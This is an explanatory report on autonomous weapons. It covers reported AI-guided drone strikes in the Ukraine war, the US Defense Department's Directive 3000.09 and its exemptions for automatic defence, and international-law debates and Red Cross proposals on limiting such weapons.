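On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with FPV drones that its agents had smuggled into Russia on trucks. The operation, called Spiderweb, destroyed or damaged as many as 41 aircraft, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*. One base was 4,300 kilometres from Ukraine, too far for a pilot's own radio to reach.

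The drones used ArduPilot, free autopilot software popular with hobbyists. Ukraine's planners entered a route from each truck to the airfield, and the software kept each drone stable and on that route. According to Janes, ArduPilot can exchange data with remote pilots over mobile phone networks, and the pilots probably took manual control near the aircraft. CEPA's *Ukraine Attack* reports that the pilots aimed at weak points that planners had marked in advance, such as fuel tanks and where the wings join the body.

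Accounts differ about what happened when the signal failed. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) says only that ArduPilot let the drones continue along their paths. In a statement quoted by Tochnyi, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, claimed that some drones that lost their signal switched to artificial intelligence and followed a planned route, and that the warhead activated automatically once the drone reached "a specifically designated target".

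The word "designated" suggests that a person had already chosen the target, which is a separate task from following a route or setting off a warhead. CEPA found no direct evidence that machine vision steered the drones at the end of their flight, though it thinks this possible. Lawfare found nothing to substantiate claims that the drones were fully autonomous.

Just Security describes a bigger role for the software, reporting that operators selected groups of targets on their screens and the drones could then identify and prioritise targets themselves. If so, software may have chosen which of several bombers to hit. The drones would still fit the American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, because a person had selected the group. The operator's selection also stayed valid for longer than it would have against tanks, because parked bombers do not scatter and few civilians walk about on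 a military airfield.

### What Ukraine reports about the V2U

The V2U is a Russian winged attack drone that has been in use since February 2025, according to Just Security. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that Ukraine's military intelligence agency says the drone's key feature is the ability to "autonomously search for and select targets". The agency examined the drone's parts and found a Chinese Leetop A203 minicomputer built around a Jetson Orin, a small processor from the American company Nvidia that can run image recognition.

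The drone has only one satellite navigation module, probably because Ukrainian jamming makes satellite navigation unreliable. It seems to navigate by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain, according to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*. The drone can fly for up to an hour at 60 kilometres an hour. A commander who launches one to search for a target may therefore be relying on hour-old information when the drone strikes, whereas the pilot in the terminal guidance example was looking at the target 40 seconds before the strike.

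The early V2U also carried a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile network. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* says operators could use the modem to take manual control, so a human could have been flying the drone in any given attack. Salon reports that variants Ukraine recovered in late 2025 no longer had the external communications equipment. A human pilot is much less likely for those variants.

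As with the Kargu-2, though, the lack of a radio link does not prove that the drone chose its own target, and neither does the processor. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* points out that the American company Skydio uses Jetson computers too, and its drones in Ukraine mostly do reconnaissance. The stored software would be better evidence, because it could show which objects the drone was looking for and whether it had instructions to attack them.

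The specialist and news reports on the V2U rely mainly on the same Ukrainian intelligence findings, so their agreement adds little independent confirmation. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says that the drone has attacked groups of people, including at markets. But an AI system generated that summary, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as the organisation's official view. The hardware and the reported removal of the radio make autonomous target selection plausible, but they don't show that it happened in any particular attack.

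### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case so far involves a different Russian drone, the cheap Molniya. On 6 July 2026 one exploded at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports that Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators believe people programmed the drone to fly to that station, and its software then picked the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone hit a wall instead.

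Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drone was one of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas. Investigators found Jetson Orin computers inside. The data on the one from this attack was not encrypted, so they could see stored pictures of the terrain and code that showed what kinds of object the drone was meant to recognise.

That is stronger evidence than Ukraine has published about the V2U, since it includes software. But officials in a country at war made the findings, and outsiders have verified only part of them. Journalists photographed the computers in two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed that these were Jetson Orins. The journalists did not publish pictures of the wreckage from the drone that killed Bubynets.

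The headline's "guided entirely by AI" overstates the machine's role. People chose the petrol station, and software chose a point within it. The software's choice matters if each tank counts as a separate target, but much less if the target was the whole station. A petrol station covers a few thousand square metres, which is tiny compared with the areas searched by the Harpy and other munitions that look for their own targets.

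Ukrainian air defence officials say that Russia had been testing such drones on petrol stations and military recruitment centres. If so, people also made what looks like the worst decision in this attack, which was to send an explosive drone to a place where civilians were filling their cars. A pilot with a perfect radio link could have obeyed the same order, but would at least have had the chance to see the student running and turn the drone away.

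### Other reports that nobody chose the target

Serhii Beskrestnov, an electronic warfare expert who advises President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, says Russia used V2U drones against petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), he says such a drone could be told to fly in a certain direction and attack the first warehouse that looks a certain way. The drone would then choose its own target, since nobody would know beforehand which warehouse it would find. Beskrestnov was explaining what the technology can do, and did not document such an attack.

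According to Salon, Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, made a similar claim about Ukraine's own weapons in July 2026. He said that Ukraine had struck Russian-occupied Crimea with a drone that chooses targets and has no radio connection to a pilot. He gave no date for the strikes and said that Ukraine had not mass-produced the drone. He had some reason to exaggerate Ukraine's technology, but his statement is significant because ministry rules require people to verify targets in the final stages, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that without a connection to the drone. Meduza knew of no deaths from these attacks.

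Drones may have killed people they selected themselves in 2024. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) bases this claim on a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry, who described a single test. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they found, and that two Russian soldiers died. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) identifies the source as Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker and technology supplier who was speaking at a press event.

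If the account of the Bakhmut test is accurate, the test is a clearer case of a machine choosing human targets than the Libyan one, in which the UN panel did not say that a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. But the account relies on the word of someone who sells drones. McAuliffe adds that the drones were reportedly preprogrammed, so they may not have picked out the soldiers themselves.

Accounts differ on whether Russia's long-range Shahed drones can identify targets on their own. A Ukrainian officer said that one version, the MS001, can, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. In September 2026, Beskrestnov still called it "a question of time" before Shaheds used AI to identify targets. McAuliffe describes some Shaheds as having terminal guidance after a person selects the target, which would be a more limited form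 of autonomy.

Most attacks still start with a person's choice. Zhluktenko said that every system now deployed keeps a human in the loop "to a significant extent", though he presumably knows more about the Ukrainian side than the Russian one. But Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as soon as 2027, according to *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026).

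### What the armed forces gain

Terminal guidance helps drones hit targets despite jamming, with little loss of human choice. Pilots can mark a target before the jamming starts, and the software can hit it more often than an inexperienced pilot would. It also helps with moving targets, because the video can reach the pilot two or three seconds late. A drone flying at 25 metres a second travels 50 to 75 metres in that time.

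Drones that choose their own targets also have advantages unrelated to jamming, because they need fewer pilots. Kramer writes that drone pilots have become prime targets. A pilot who uses terminal guidance still has to control the drone for most of the flight, but a crew that launches a V2U-like drone could leave at once. One crew could also launch many more drones, which matters to Ukraine because Russia has roughly three times its manpower.

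Some pilots avoid radio jamming without relying on autonomy by controlling their drones through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone. The pilot can watch until impact and turn the drone away at the last moment. The cable adds weight, can snag and limits the drone's range, so it is unsuitable for strikes hundreds of kilometres away. But for short attacks near the front, it weakens the claim that a drone must be able to complete its attack without a pilot.

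### Decoys, civilians and attacks nobody can stop

Both sides use inflatable tanks and fake guns as decoys, which can fool people and software. CSIS reports that frequently retrained software can spot decoys that a tired pilot would miss. It also lists decoys among the main problems for such software, so the advantage probably goes to whichever side has adapted most recently. Striking a decoy mostly harms the attacker, who loses a drone, but the error is much more serious when the software mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one.

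Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that the software can distinguish a tank from a human, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian. One Ukrainian kit, ZIR, can recognise civilian cars and minivans, according to CSIS. This is useful if the drone is instructed to avoid them, but soldiers also travel in civilian vehicles, and recognising a minivan does not reveal who is inside.

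Defenders of autonomous weapons can argue that human operators have not kept civilians safe. Truth Hounds' *Killzone* (2025) counts at least 313 civilians and 135 vehicles affected by drone attacks in the city of Kherson between March and May 2025, and concludes that Russia increasingly uses short-range drones for arbitrary violence. The pilot of a Shahed saw a bus carrying miners and decided to strike it, according to Beskrestnov in UNN's *Enemy drone operators deliberately attacked civilians*. Human control protects civilians only when the operator wants to protect them, but this argument does not help a commander who wants to spare civilians and whose software cannot recognise them. The Kyiv Independent reported in 2025 that Ukraine would not let its deep-strike drones choose targets any time soon, because they fly over Russian cities.

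The lack of any means of recall is harder to address. A designer could make a drone destroy itself when its link breaks, as Latvia's Blaze interceptor does, according to UNIAN. Jamming would make an attack drone built that way useless. A compromise would be to let the drone continue only briefly after losing the link, and only towards the object the pilot marked.

Artillery shells also cannot be recalled, and they have no cameras. Some experts told Kramer that weapons that can observe a target before striking might be safer than unguided ones. That is a fair argument for terminal guidance, which only adjusts the final approach to a target that a person has just chosen. It is weaker for a drone that searches for an hour, since an artillery crew at least knows where it aimed. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* quotes an expert who warns that an error during a 200-kilometre flight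 could make such a drone a threat to civilians or to the troops who launched it.

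## The United States directive on autonomy in weapons

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 classes both a ship gun that fires by itself and a drone that hunts for tanks as autonomous weapons. Senior Pentagon officials must approve the drone twice, but the gun can be exempt from their review. The department issued the directive in November 2012 and replaced it with a revised version in January 2023. It is the clearest published rule that treats defence differently from other uses of force. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls the original the world's first policy on such weapons, though his Pentagon office wrote the revision, so he is not a neutral judge.

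### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive covers weapons that select their own targets and guided weapons that attack targets a person has selected. It excludes cyber weapons, unarmed drones, unguided munitions and mines. The main American policy on weapons that attack without a person's approval therefore does not cover anti-personnel mines.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires every weapon it covers to pass realistic tests and a legal review. Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon also needs a senior review before formal development, which follows research and prototyping, and another before fielding, when it is put into operational use. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve development. For fielding, the under secretary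 for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

Before development, the officials check that the design limits attacks to the time and area the commander intends and accounts for the risk to anything that is not a target. Before fielding, they review test results, operators' training and whether programmers can correct the software quickly if it goes wrong. An approved weapon must go through both reviews again if its software, mission, surroundings or targets change so much that the old approval no longer covers them.

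Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, as long as they have no mode in which they are meant to choose their own targets
- operator-supervised weapons that attack objects to stop a time-critical or saturation attack on a base with people in it, or on a crewed ship, vehicle or aircraft
- operator-supervised weapons that attack objects to defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations
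- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as some kinds of jamming

The exemption for jamming is not limited to defence. An unsupervised machine may search for enemy radars and jam them as part of an attack without the senior review. The policy is therefore lenient towards both defence and force that is unlikely to kill anyone directly.

The exemption from senior review for semi-autonomous weapons does not cover a drone that also has a mode in which it is meant to choose targets itself. Such a drone needs the review even if its crews always use the mode in which a person approves each attack. Anduril's Altius drone could be an example, depending on what its users intend.

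### The conditions for automatic defence

A weapon that defends a base or a crewed ship must meet several conditions to be exempt, including supervision by an operator who can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The operator does not have to approve the engagement. A tank's crew, for example, can only stop the tank's protection system from firing again. Whether that is enough depends on how much damage is unacceptable, which the directive does not define.

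The weapon must also be for "local defense", another term that the directive does not define or limit to a specific distance. Its ordinary meaning would exclude a drone sent to destroy missile launchers 100 kilometres away, even if those launchers threatened the base. The requirement that the weapon "intercept" an attack would also exclude the drone, because "intercept" suggests stopping something already on its way.

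The attack must be time-critical or a saturation attack. The directive does not define either term by a number of seconds or incoming weapons. An attack that overwhelms one operator may be manageable for two, so a base could make automatic fire look necessary by understaffing its control room.

People must be present in whatever the weapon protects, so an ammunition dump with nobody in it would not qualify. This condition fits the usual argument for automatic defence, that people under attack could die in the time it takes a person to approve the shot.

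Finally, the weapon may select only materiel targets. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) instead allowed any target "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". The two wordings probably have much the same effect. Neither exempts a sentry gun that shoots at people, but both seem to allow crewed aircraft as targets, such as the Tornado that a Patriot shot down in 2003.

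Officials assess these conditions against the armed forces' intended use of a weapon, before anyone knows what attack will come. Commanders must get the senior approval that was originally waived before they use or modify an exempt weapon in a way the exemptions do not cover.

### What changed in 2023

The revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, according to Breaking Defense, and added a flowchart and a working group to advise on which weapons need review. It imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons, but it widened the exemption for defence in two places.

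The 2012 directive exempted weapons from senior review if they were for the "static defense" of crewed bases or the "onboard defense" of crewed ships and vehicles. Since 2023 the exemption has also covered networked defence, in which the weapon can be somewhere other than the base or ship it protects, such as a gun on one destroyer that defends another.

A network can help defenders detect an attack sooner. A radar 30 kilometres in front of a base can add 100 seconds of warning against a missile flying at 300 metres a second. But this also gives a person more time to approve the shot, which weakens the reason for letting the machine fire by itself. The operator may also be too far from the weapon to walk over and disable it if the network fails, as the Gettysburg's data link did in combat.

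The other addition is the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles. The weapon must be supervised and attack only materiel targets, but its use isn't limited to local defence or to time-critical or saturation attacks. On paper, a weapon can therefore be used more freely to protect an uncrewed boat than a crewed destroyer. Taken literally, the exemption might cover a supervised drone that bombs a radar because the radar could guide a missile towards another drone. This broad reading is hard to dismiss because the drafters spelled out the limits for crewed ships and bases in the preceding paragraph and left them out here, though they may have thought that the word "defending" ruled it out. Neither the directive's rules nor Horowitz's article explains why the limits differ.

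The 2023 directive omits two safeguards from the 2012 version, but other rules limit the effect of both omissions. The 2012 directive barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from selecting new targets if their radio link failed. A drone designed to select new targets after losing its link would now count as having an autonomous mode, so it would need senior review unless another exemption covered it. The 2012 directive also let the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review in urgent cases, but not the legal review. The 2023 waiver doesn't include that exception, but it also doesn't apply to a separate paragraph that requires a legal review of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon.

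### Three imagined weapons

A destroyer's automatic gun that fires at incoming missiles while a sailor watches would be exempt from senior approval under both versions of the directive, because the gun protects a crew, it attacks objects, and the missiles arrive within seconds. The Navy would need senior approval if it wanted the gun to target people on a pier.

Suppose an armed drone flies beside a surveillance drone and shoots down anything that attacks it. Under the 2012 directive, this escort would have needed senior approval because the surveillance drone has no crew. The 2023 version exempts the escort, provided that an operator can stop it. If jamming cuts the radio link and the escort keeps firing, nobody is supervising it. Its designers could make it hold fire whenever the link drops, but an enemy could then leave both drones undefended by jamming the link.

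A third drone searches 100 square kilometres and attacks any vehicle that its camera matches to an enemy tank. It needs approval before development and again before fielding, even if its owner is repelling an invasion, because the exemption covers only intercepting attacks on particular bases, ships and vehicles.

The table adds two variations.

| Imagined weapon | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
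|---|---|---|
| Supervised gun defending its own crewed ship against missiles | Exempt | Exempt |
| The same gun defending another crewed ship | Senior approval | Exempt |
| Supervised drone defending a surveillance drone | Senior approval | Exempt |
| Drone that steers itself into a tank an operator has marked | Exempt | Exempt |
| Drone that searches for any enemy tank | Senior approval | Senior approval |

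### No ban and no rule that a person approves each shot

The directive requires permission for the tank hunter but does not make it illegal. Horowitz writes that many people inside the Pentagon believed it was illegal. Officials may reject a particular weapon, but the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon and does not restrict research, prototypes or experiments. Just Security knew of no reports by July 2026 that the United States had deployed an offensive weapon of this kind, though the Pentagon had not directly denied doing so.

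The directive also does not require a person to approve each shot. The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in it, and Horowitz says his office left it out on purpose. Senior officials have nonetheless described such a requirement, as the colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office did in 2021. Horowitz mentions one exception outside the directive, a 2022 policy document that commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for decisions on using nuclear weapons.

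### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates.

Horowitz thinks people exercise judgement mainly when they decide to use the weapon. With the Phalanx, a commander authorises the ship's defence and an operator switches the gun to automatic. He adds that the gun has worked "safely for decades", but in 1991 the Jarrett's Phalanx fired a burst into the battleship Missouri. He then imagines a missile that a pilot launches where radio links do not work, so nobody can call it back. It uses image recognition to find an enemy aircraft. He still finds human judgement in the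 commander's authorisation and the pilot's launch.

This position is coherent and puts responsibility on identifiable people. But any weapon that someone deliberately launches seems to involve judgement in this sense, including a munition that searches a whole province for a day. The directive's rule on time and place is a more useful limit. A weapon must finish its attack within the period and area that its commander and operator intend, or else stop or ask the operator for further instructions. The 2012 version limited only the time, and the revision added the area. Neither version sets a maximum, so a careless commander can intend a very large area.

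Horowitz accepts that surroundings matter. He thinks autonomous weapons are easier to justify in "cleaner" places, and he expects an autonomous tank to need much more human oversight than a weapon that attacks ships or aircraft.

### When a group of targets breaks up

A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. The 2012 directive did not define this phrase, but the 2023 version defines it as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks, and excludes a general class or a particular model. Without that definition, an operator could have "selected" every tank of one model in a country and called the weapon semi-autonomous.

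The definition does not specify how long a group of targets continues to count as a group. In Just Security's example of a tank formation that scatters before a swarm of drones arrives, 20 minutes pass between the sighting and the attack. At 30 kilometres an hour, each tank could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of its original position. That area, about 314 square kilometres, may contain other tanks, including friendly ones. Software that recognises the tank model may not be able to tell which tanks belonged to the formation. If it cannot, the drones would be targeting a type of tank, which the definition excludes.

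The rule on time and place partly settles the question. If the commander had allowed the swarm 10 minutes and a circle 2 kilometres across, the drones would have to stop or ask for instructions at those limits. With an hour and the whole valley, they could continue, but it would be unclear whether they were still semi-autonomous. Just Security calls on the Pentagon to clarify such cases.

### Human Rights Watch's objections and the reply

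In 2023 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic criticised the revision for leaving "appropriate" undefined and for not specifying who decides what it means. They also objected that officials could still approve a weapon that targets people, and that the deputy secretary could waive the review when the need was urgent. They accepted that the exemption for defence against objects "may be legitimate", so their dispute with the Pentagon is mostly about weapons outside that exemption. They want a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

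Some of their objections to the wording are weaker. The 2012 directive was meant to "ensure" that weapons were robust, while the new one sets a standard of "sufficient confidence". No test can rule out rare mistakes, so the new wording is more realistic, although it leaves open how much confidence is sufficient. The new definition of "unintended engagement" still includes unacceptable collateral damage, although Human Rights Watch also feared that it would ignore harm to things near the target.

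Secrecy is a more serious problem, because it prevents outsiders from judging how strict the review is. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. The Congressional Research Service still knew of none in 2022, and in January 2023 an official declined to discuss individual weapons. Outsiders cannot tell whether the United States was not developing any weapon that needed review or whether officials may have interpreted the exemptions generously.

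Horowitz replies that the reviews apply standards that every weapon should meet anyway. A weapon that troops could not use lawfully would fail them, and he thinks it would be harder to show that software can identify a lawful human target than an enemy ship. He also rejects the critics' preferred standard, "meaningful human control", as the United States does at the UN talks in Geneva, because many existing guided weapons would not meet it. That is a good objection to requiring constant control, but it does not answer the request for a ban on targeting people, which would not affect most of those weapons.

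### The disputes and documents of 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, over fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic said that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report. Its position on the final decision went further than Directive 3000.09. The company was blacklisted as a supply chain risk after it refused to let Claude be used in autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*.

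The same Bloomberg report revealed that the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The doctrine describes a move from systems in which a human starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both can be true, because the doctrine is about the future and the official was describing current practice. But the directive does not require what the official described, and the reply is consistent with the Phalanx's automatic mode only if that gun's software does not count as AI.

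The doctrine also gives AI a larger role in finding targets for people to approve. Such software compares data from many sensors and proposes targets to a commander or analyst. If that person makes a real choice among them, the weapon that carries out the strike is still semi-autonomous. But the choice can become a formality, because an officer who receives 100 proposals an hour has 36 seconds for each and may see only the evidence the software has picked out. These conditions can encourage the automation bias that affected Patriot crews, and the doctrine itself warns against over-reliance on AI. Some targeting experts hope software could also catch mistakes, for example by checking a proposed target against public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to examine.

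CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that command software should count as an autonomous weapon if it can select targets and order attacks without further human action. This would prevent an armed force from avoiding review by moving the decision from the drone to a computer at headquarters. The current directive may already cover some of these cases. It defines an operator as a person, so a target chosen only by software has not been selected by an operator. A revision could make that explicit.

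President Trump ordered a revision on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised version had appeared publicly by early December. The memorandum does not require the Pentagon to publish the update, so the department may have met the deadline without releasing the text. The 2023 version remains the latest one publicly available.

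The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together, with initial capability due by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Support in Congress is uncertain, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

The Pentagon may not always follow its existing guidance. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials working on 10 military AI projects, some of which identify targets. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible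 AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. But Directive 3000.09 requires a monitoring plan before an autonomous weapon passes its final senior review. The office that helps teach the principles had also filled only three of its 10 posts by February.

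## International law and the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

The US directive makes automatic defence easier to approve than automatic attack, but the law of war applies the same rules to both. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines "attacks" as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". Legally, a ship's gun that shoots down an incoming missile is therefore carrying out an attack, just like a munition that dives onto a tank.

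The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, but most governments accept its basic rules on attack as customary law, which binds countries whether or not they have joined.

### What the rules require

Under the rule of distinction, armed forces may direct attacks only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians or their property. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm its planners expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule on precautions requires planners to do what is feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, and to call off an attack that turns out to break either of the other two rules.

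A missile heading for a warship over open sea raises few of these questions. It is a military object with nobody aboard who could surrender, and there are no houses beneath it. A captain can settle most of the legal issues before the missile appears. But a vehicle in a town may be an ambulance, or its crew may be trying to surrender, and the likely harm to civilians depends on who is in the street at that moment.

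Shooting down a missile over a town is a case in between. Falling debris may kill people, but so may the missile if it gets through. People can judge in advance that a rocket heading for a block of flats will nearly always do more harm than its fragments. That judgment is harder to make about a small drone that may only be taking photographs.

The protocol also sets slightly weaker requirements for forces at sea. Its detailed rules mainly protect civilians on land, while Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air. These precautions would still include checking for airliners.

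These rules do little to prevent friendly fire. The principle of distinction protects civilians, but the three people Patriot missiles killed in 2003 were allied aircrew. Armed forces have to prevent such deaths through their own procedures.

### Who verifies the target

In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks. The attacker must gather information, judge how reliable it is, decide whether the law allows an attack on that kind of object, and confirm that the particular object about to be hit is of that kind. A commander can decide in advance that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, but the attacker must still confirm that the object a sensor has just detected is a launcher and not, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van.

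If a weapon picks its own target, it has to make that last check itself after someone has switched it on. The Harpy does so by matching a radar signal. Sari's second example, the Israeli SPICE-250 bomb, has a mode that compares its camera images with learned features of a type of target. He thinks the bomb does more of the checking than the Harpy, because its software relies on visual features as proxies for the legally relevant ones.

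The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes a stricter view. According to Sari, it holds that people must judge whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate this to a machine. Whoever activates the weapon must therefore be satisfied, at that moment, that every strike it could make throughout its area and period of operation would be lawful. Sari objects that there is no specific target to judge at that point. He argues that the ICRC's principle, taken literally, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, a conclusion the ICRC rejects.

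Sari is right about the logic, but the ICRC's test is still usable when the area is small and nearly empty. A ship gun that opens fire at 3.7 kilometres covers a circle of about 43 square kilometres. A captain who switches it on for ten minutes can check most of what is in that circle or could enter it in that time, though an airliner flying at 250 metres a second could arrive from 150 kilometres away. The commander of a loitering munition that can search 720 square kilometres in two hours has far more to check.

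Sari sees three ways to meet the duties that arise after activation. The weapon can hand the decision back to a person, make the legal assessment itself, or hold fire whenever civilians might be harmed. Handing back the decision takes too long against a fast missile, and Sari notes that machines are widely thought incapable of judging proportionality. Holding fire makes sense for a weapon hunting tanks, since its owner usually loses only a chance to attack, but a warship whose gun held fire because of a nearby fishing boat could lose its crew.

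### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC does not want to ban all autonomous weapons. Its representative Laurent Gisel told reporters that two kinds were "the most unacceptable", according to Al-Monitor (2026). These are unpredictable weapons, whose effects their operators cannot adequately anticipate, and weapons that directly target people. In a working paper for the UN talks, the ICRC (2026) argues that weapons that target people endanger soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering. It also fears that police would use them, although human rights law allows force only as a last resort.

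*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction (2025)* argues that the principle of distinction limits when and where armed forces may use autonomous weapons but "cannot underpin any blanket prohibitions" on existing or near-future ones. This is a fair objection to a ban based only on the danger to civilians, since some battlefields have no civilians. It does not answer the concern about surrender, because soldiers can surrender on those battlefields too.

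For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposes restrictions. Its earlier position (ICRC, 2022) would limit the types of target, the area, duration and scale of use, and the situations in which armed forces may use the weapon. It would also require effective human supervision and the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off in time. The ICRC's summary of its 2026 paper recommends allowing only "military objectives by nature" as targets. These include missiles and tanks but not bridges or ordinary lorries, which become lawful targets only because of their use or location.

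The table applies these limits to defences in automatic mode. The results are inferences from the proposal, not rulings by the ICRC.

| Defence and setting | In its favour | Main difficulty | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx firing at missiles over open sea | Military target, small area, operator can break off | Aircraft may match its tests | Passes |
| Tank protection system in open country | Fires only at incoming projectiles | Crew can stop only later shots | Passes if that is enough supervision |
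| The same system in a town | As above | Residents may be within reach of the blast | Doubtful |
| Patriot in closed airspace | Few civilian aircraft to misidentify | Long range and hard-to-predict software | Probably passes |
| Patriot near busy air routes | Operator can abort the missile | Airliners may be misclassified | Doubtful |
| Sentry gun firing at people | Fixed place, can be switched off | Its target is a person | Prohibited |

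The ICRC gives situations without civilians as an example of where autonomous weapons might be acceptable. As a fixed rule, this limit would forbid automatic interception of rockets over the cities that most need it, including by Iron Dome's automatic mode, if it has one. A sensible treaty would have to account for how the danger from an interception compares with the danger from the rocket.

Most established defences could therefore stay in use under the ICRC's limits without an exemption for defensive weapons. The limits would constrain the Harpy much more. Its targets are military by nature, but it can search for hours, and operators of the original version cannot intervene after launch.

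### Whether the line between offence and defence holds

The best reason for treating defensive weapons differently is that they respond to a weapon somebody else has already launched. An incoming missile's flight is strong evidence that it is a lawful target, and a defensive system that works properly does not fire until one appears. A machine that searches for parked tanks, by contrast, can start an exchange of fire on its own.

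Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a draft paper dated 3 November, accept that defensive force is generally easier to justify and tends to be given more latitude. But they think the weapons themselves are difficult to classify as offensive or defensive, because so much depends on how people use them.

Some air defence weapons can also hit targets on the ground or at sea. Russia has fired S-300 air defence missiles at ground targets in Ukraine, and newer versions of the Phalanx gun can shoot at small boats. These examples are a stronger argument against exempting a particular missile or gun from rules on autonomous weapons than against exempting a particular use. A captain can allow automatic fire at incoming missiles and still require an operator's approval to fire at boats. Similarly, somebody has to choose the building before an S-300 is aimed at it.

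Automatic defence may also make attacking less risky. A tank with a protection system can drive into streets that its crew would otherwise avoid, and the Gettysburg was guarding a carrier whose jets were bombing Yemen. This matters for strategy, but a rocket flying at a tank is the same threat whether the tank is advancing or retreating. International law likewise has separate rules for whether a country may use force at all and for how it conducts each attack.

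Lundgren and Wood suggest mobility as a rough guide to whether a weapon is offensive or defensive. A weapon fixed to a place or a vehicle will often be defending it, while an offensive weapon usually needs to move. The guide works for the Phalanx, which is bolted to a ship, and for the Harpy. It is less useful for interceptor drones, which fly freely but are used for defence. An interceptor can also switch from defence to attack in a single flight if it follows a hostile drone back across the front and attacks the crew that launched it.

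They also recommend stating whether a weapon targets people or objects. They argue that machines can often recognise objects by distinctive features, that some targets have nobody inside, and that regulation is less urgent for weapons limited to objects. This distinction explains why a ship gun and a sentry gun deserve different treatment although both are defensive. The ship gun and the Harpy both target objects, so the limits on area and duration distinguish them better.

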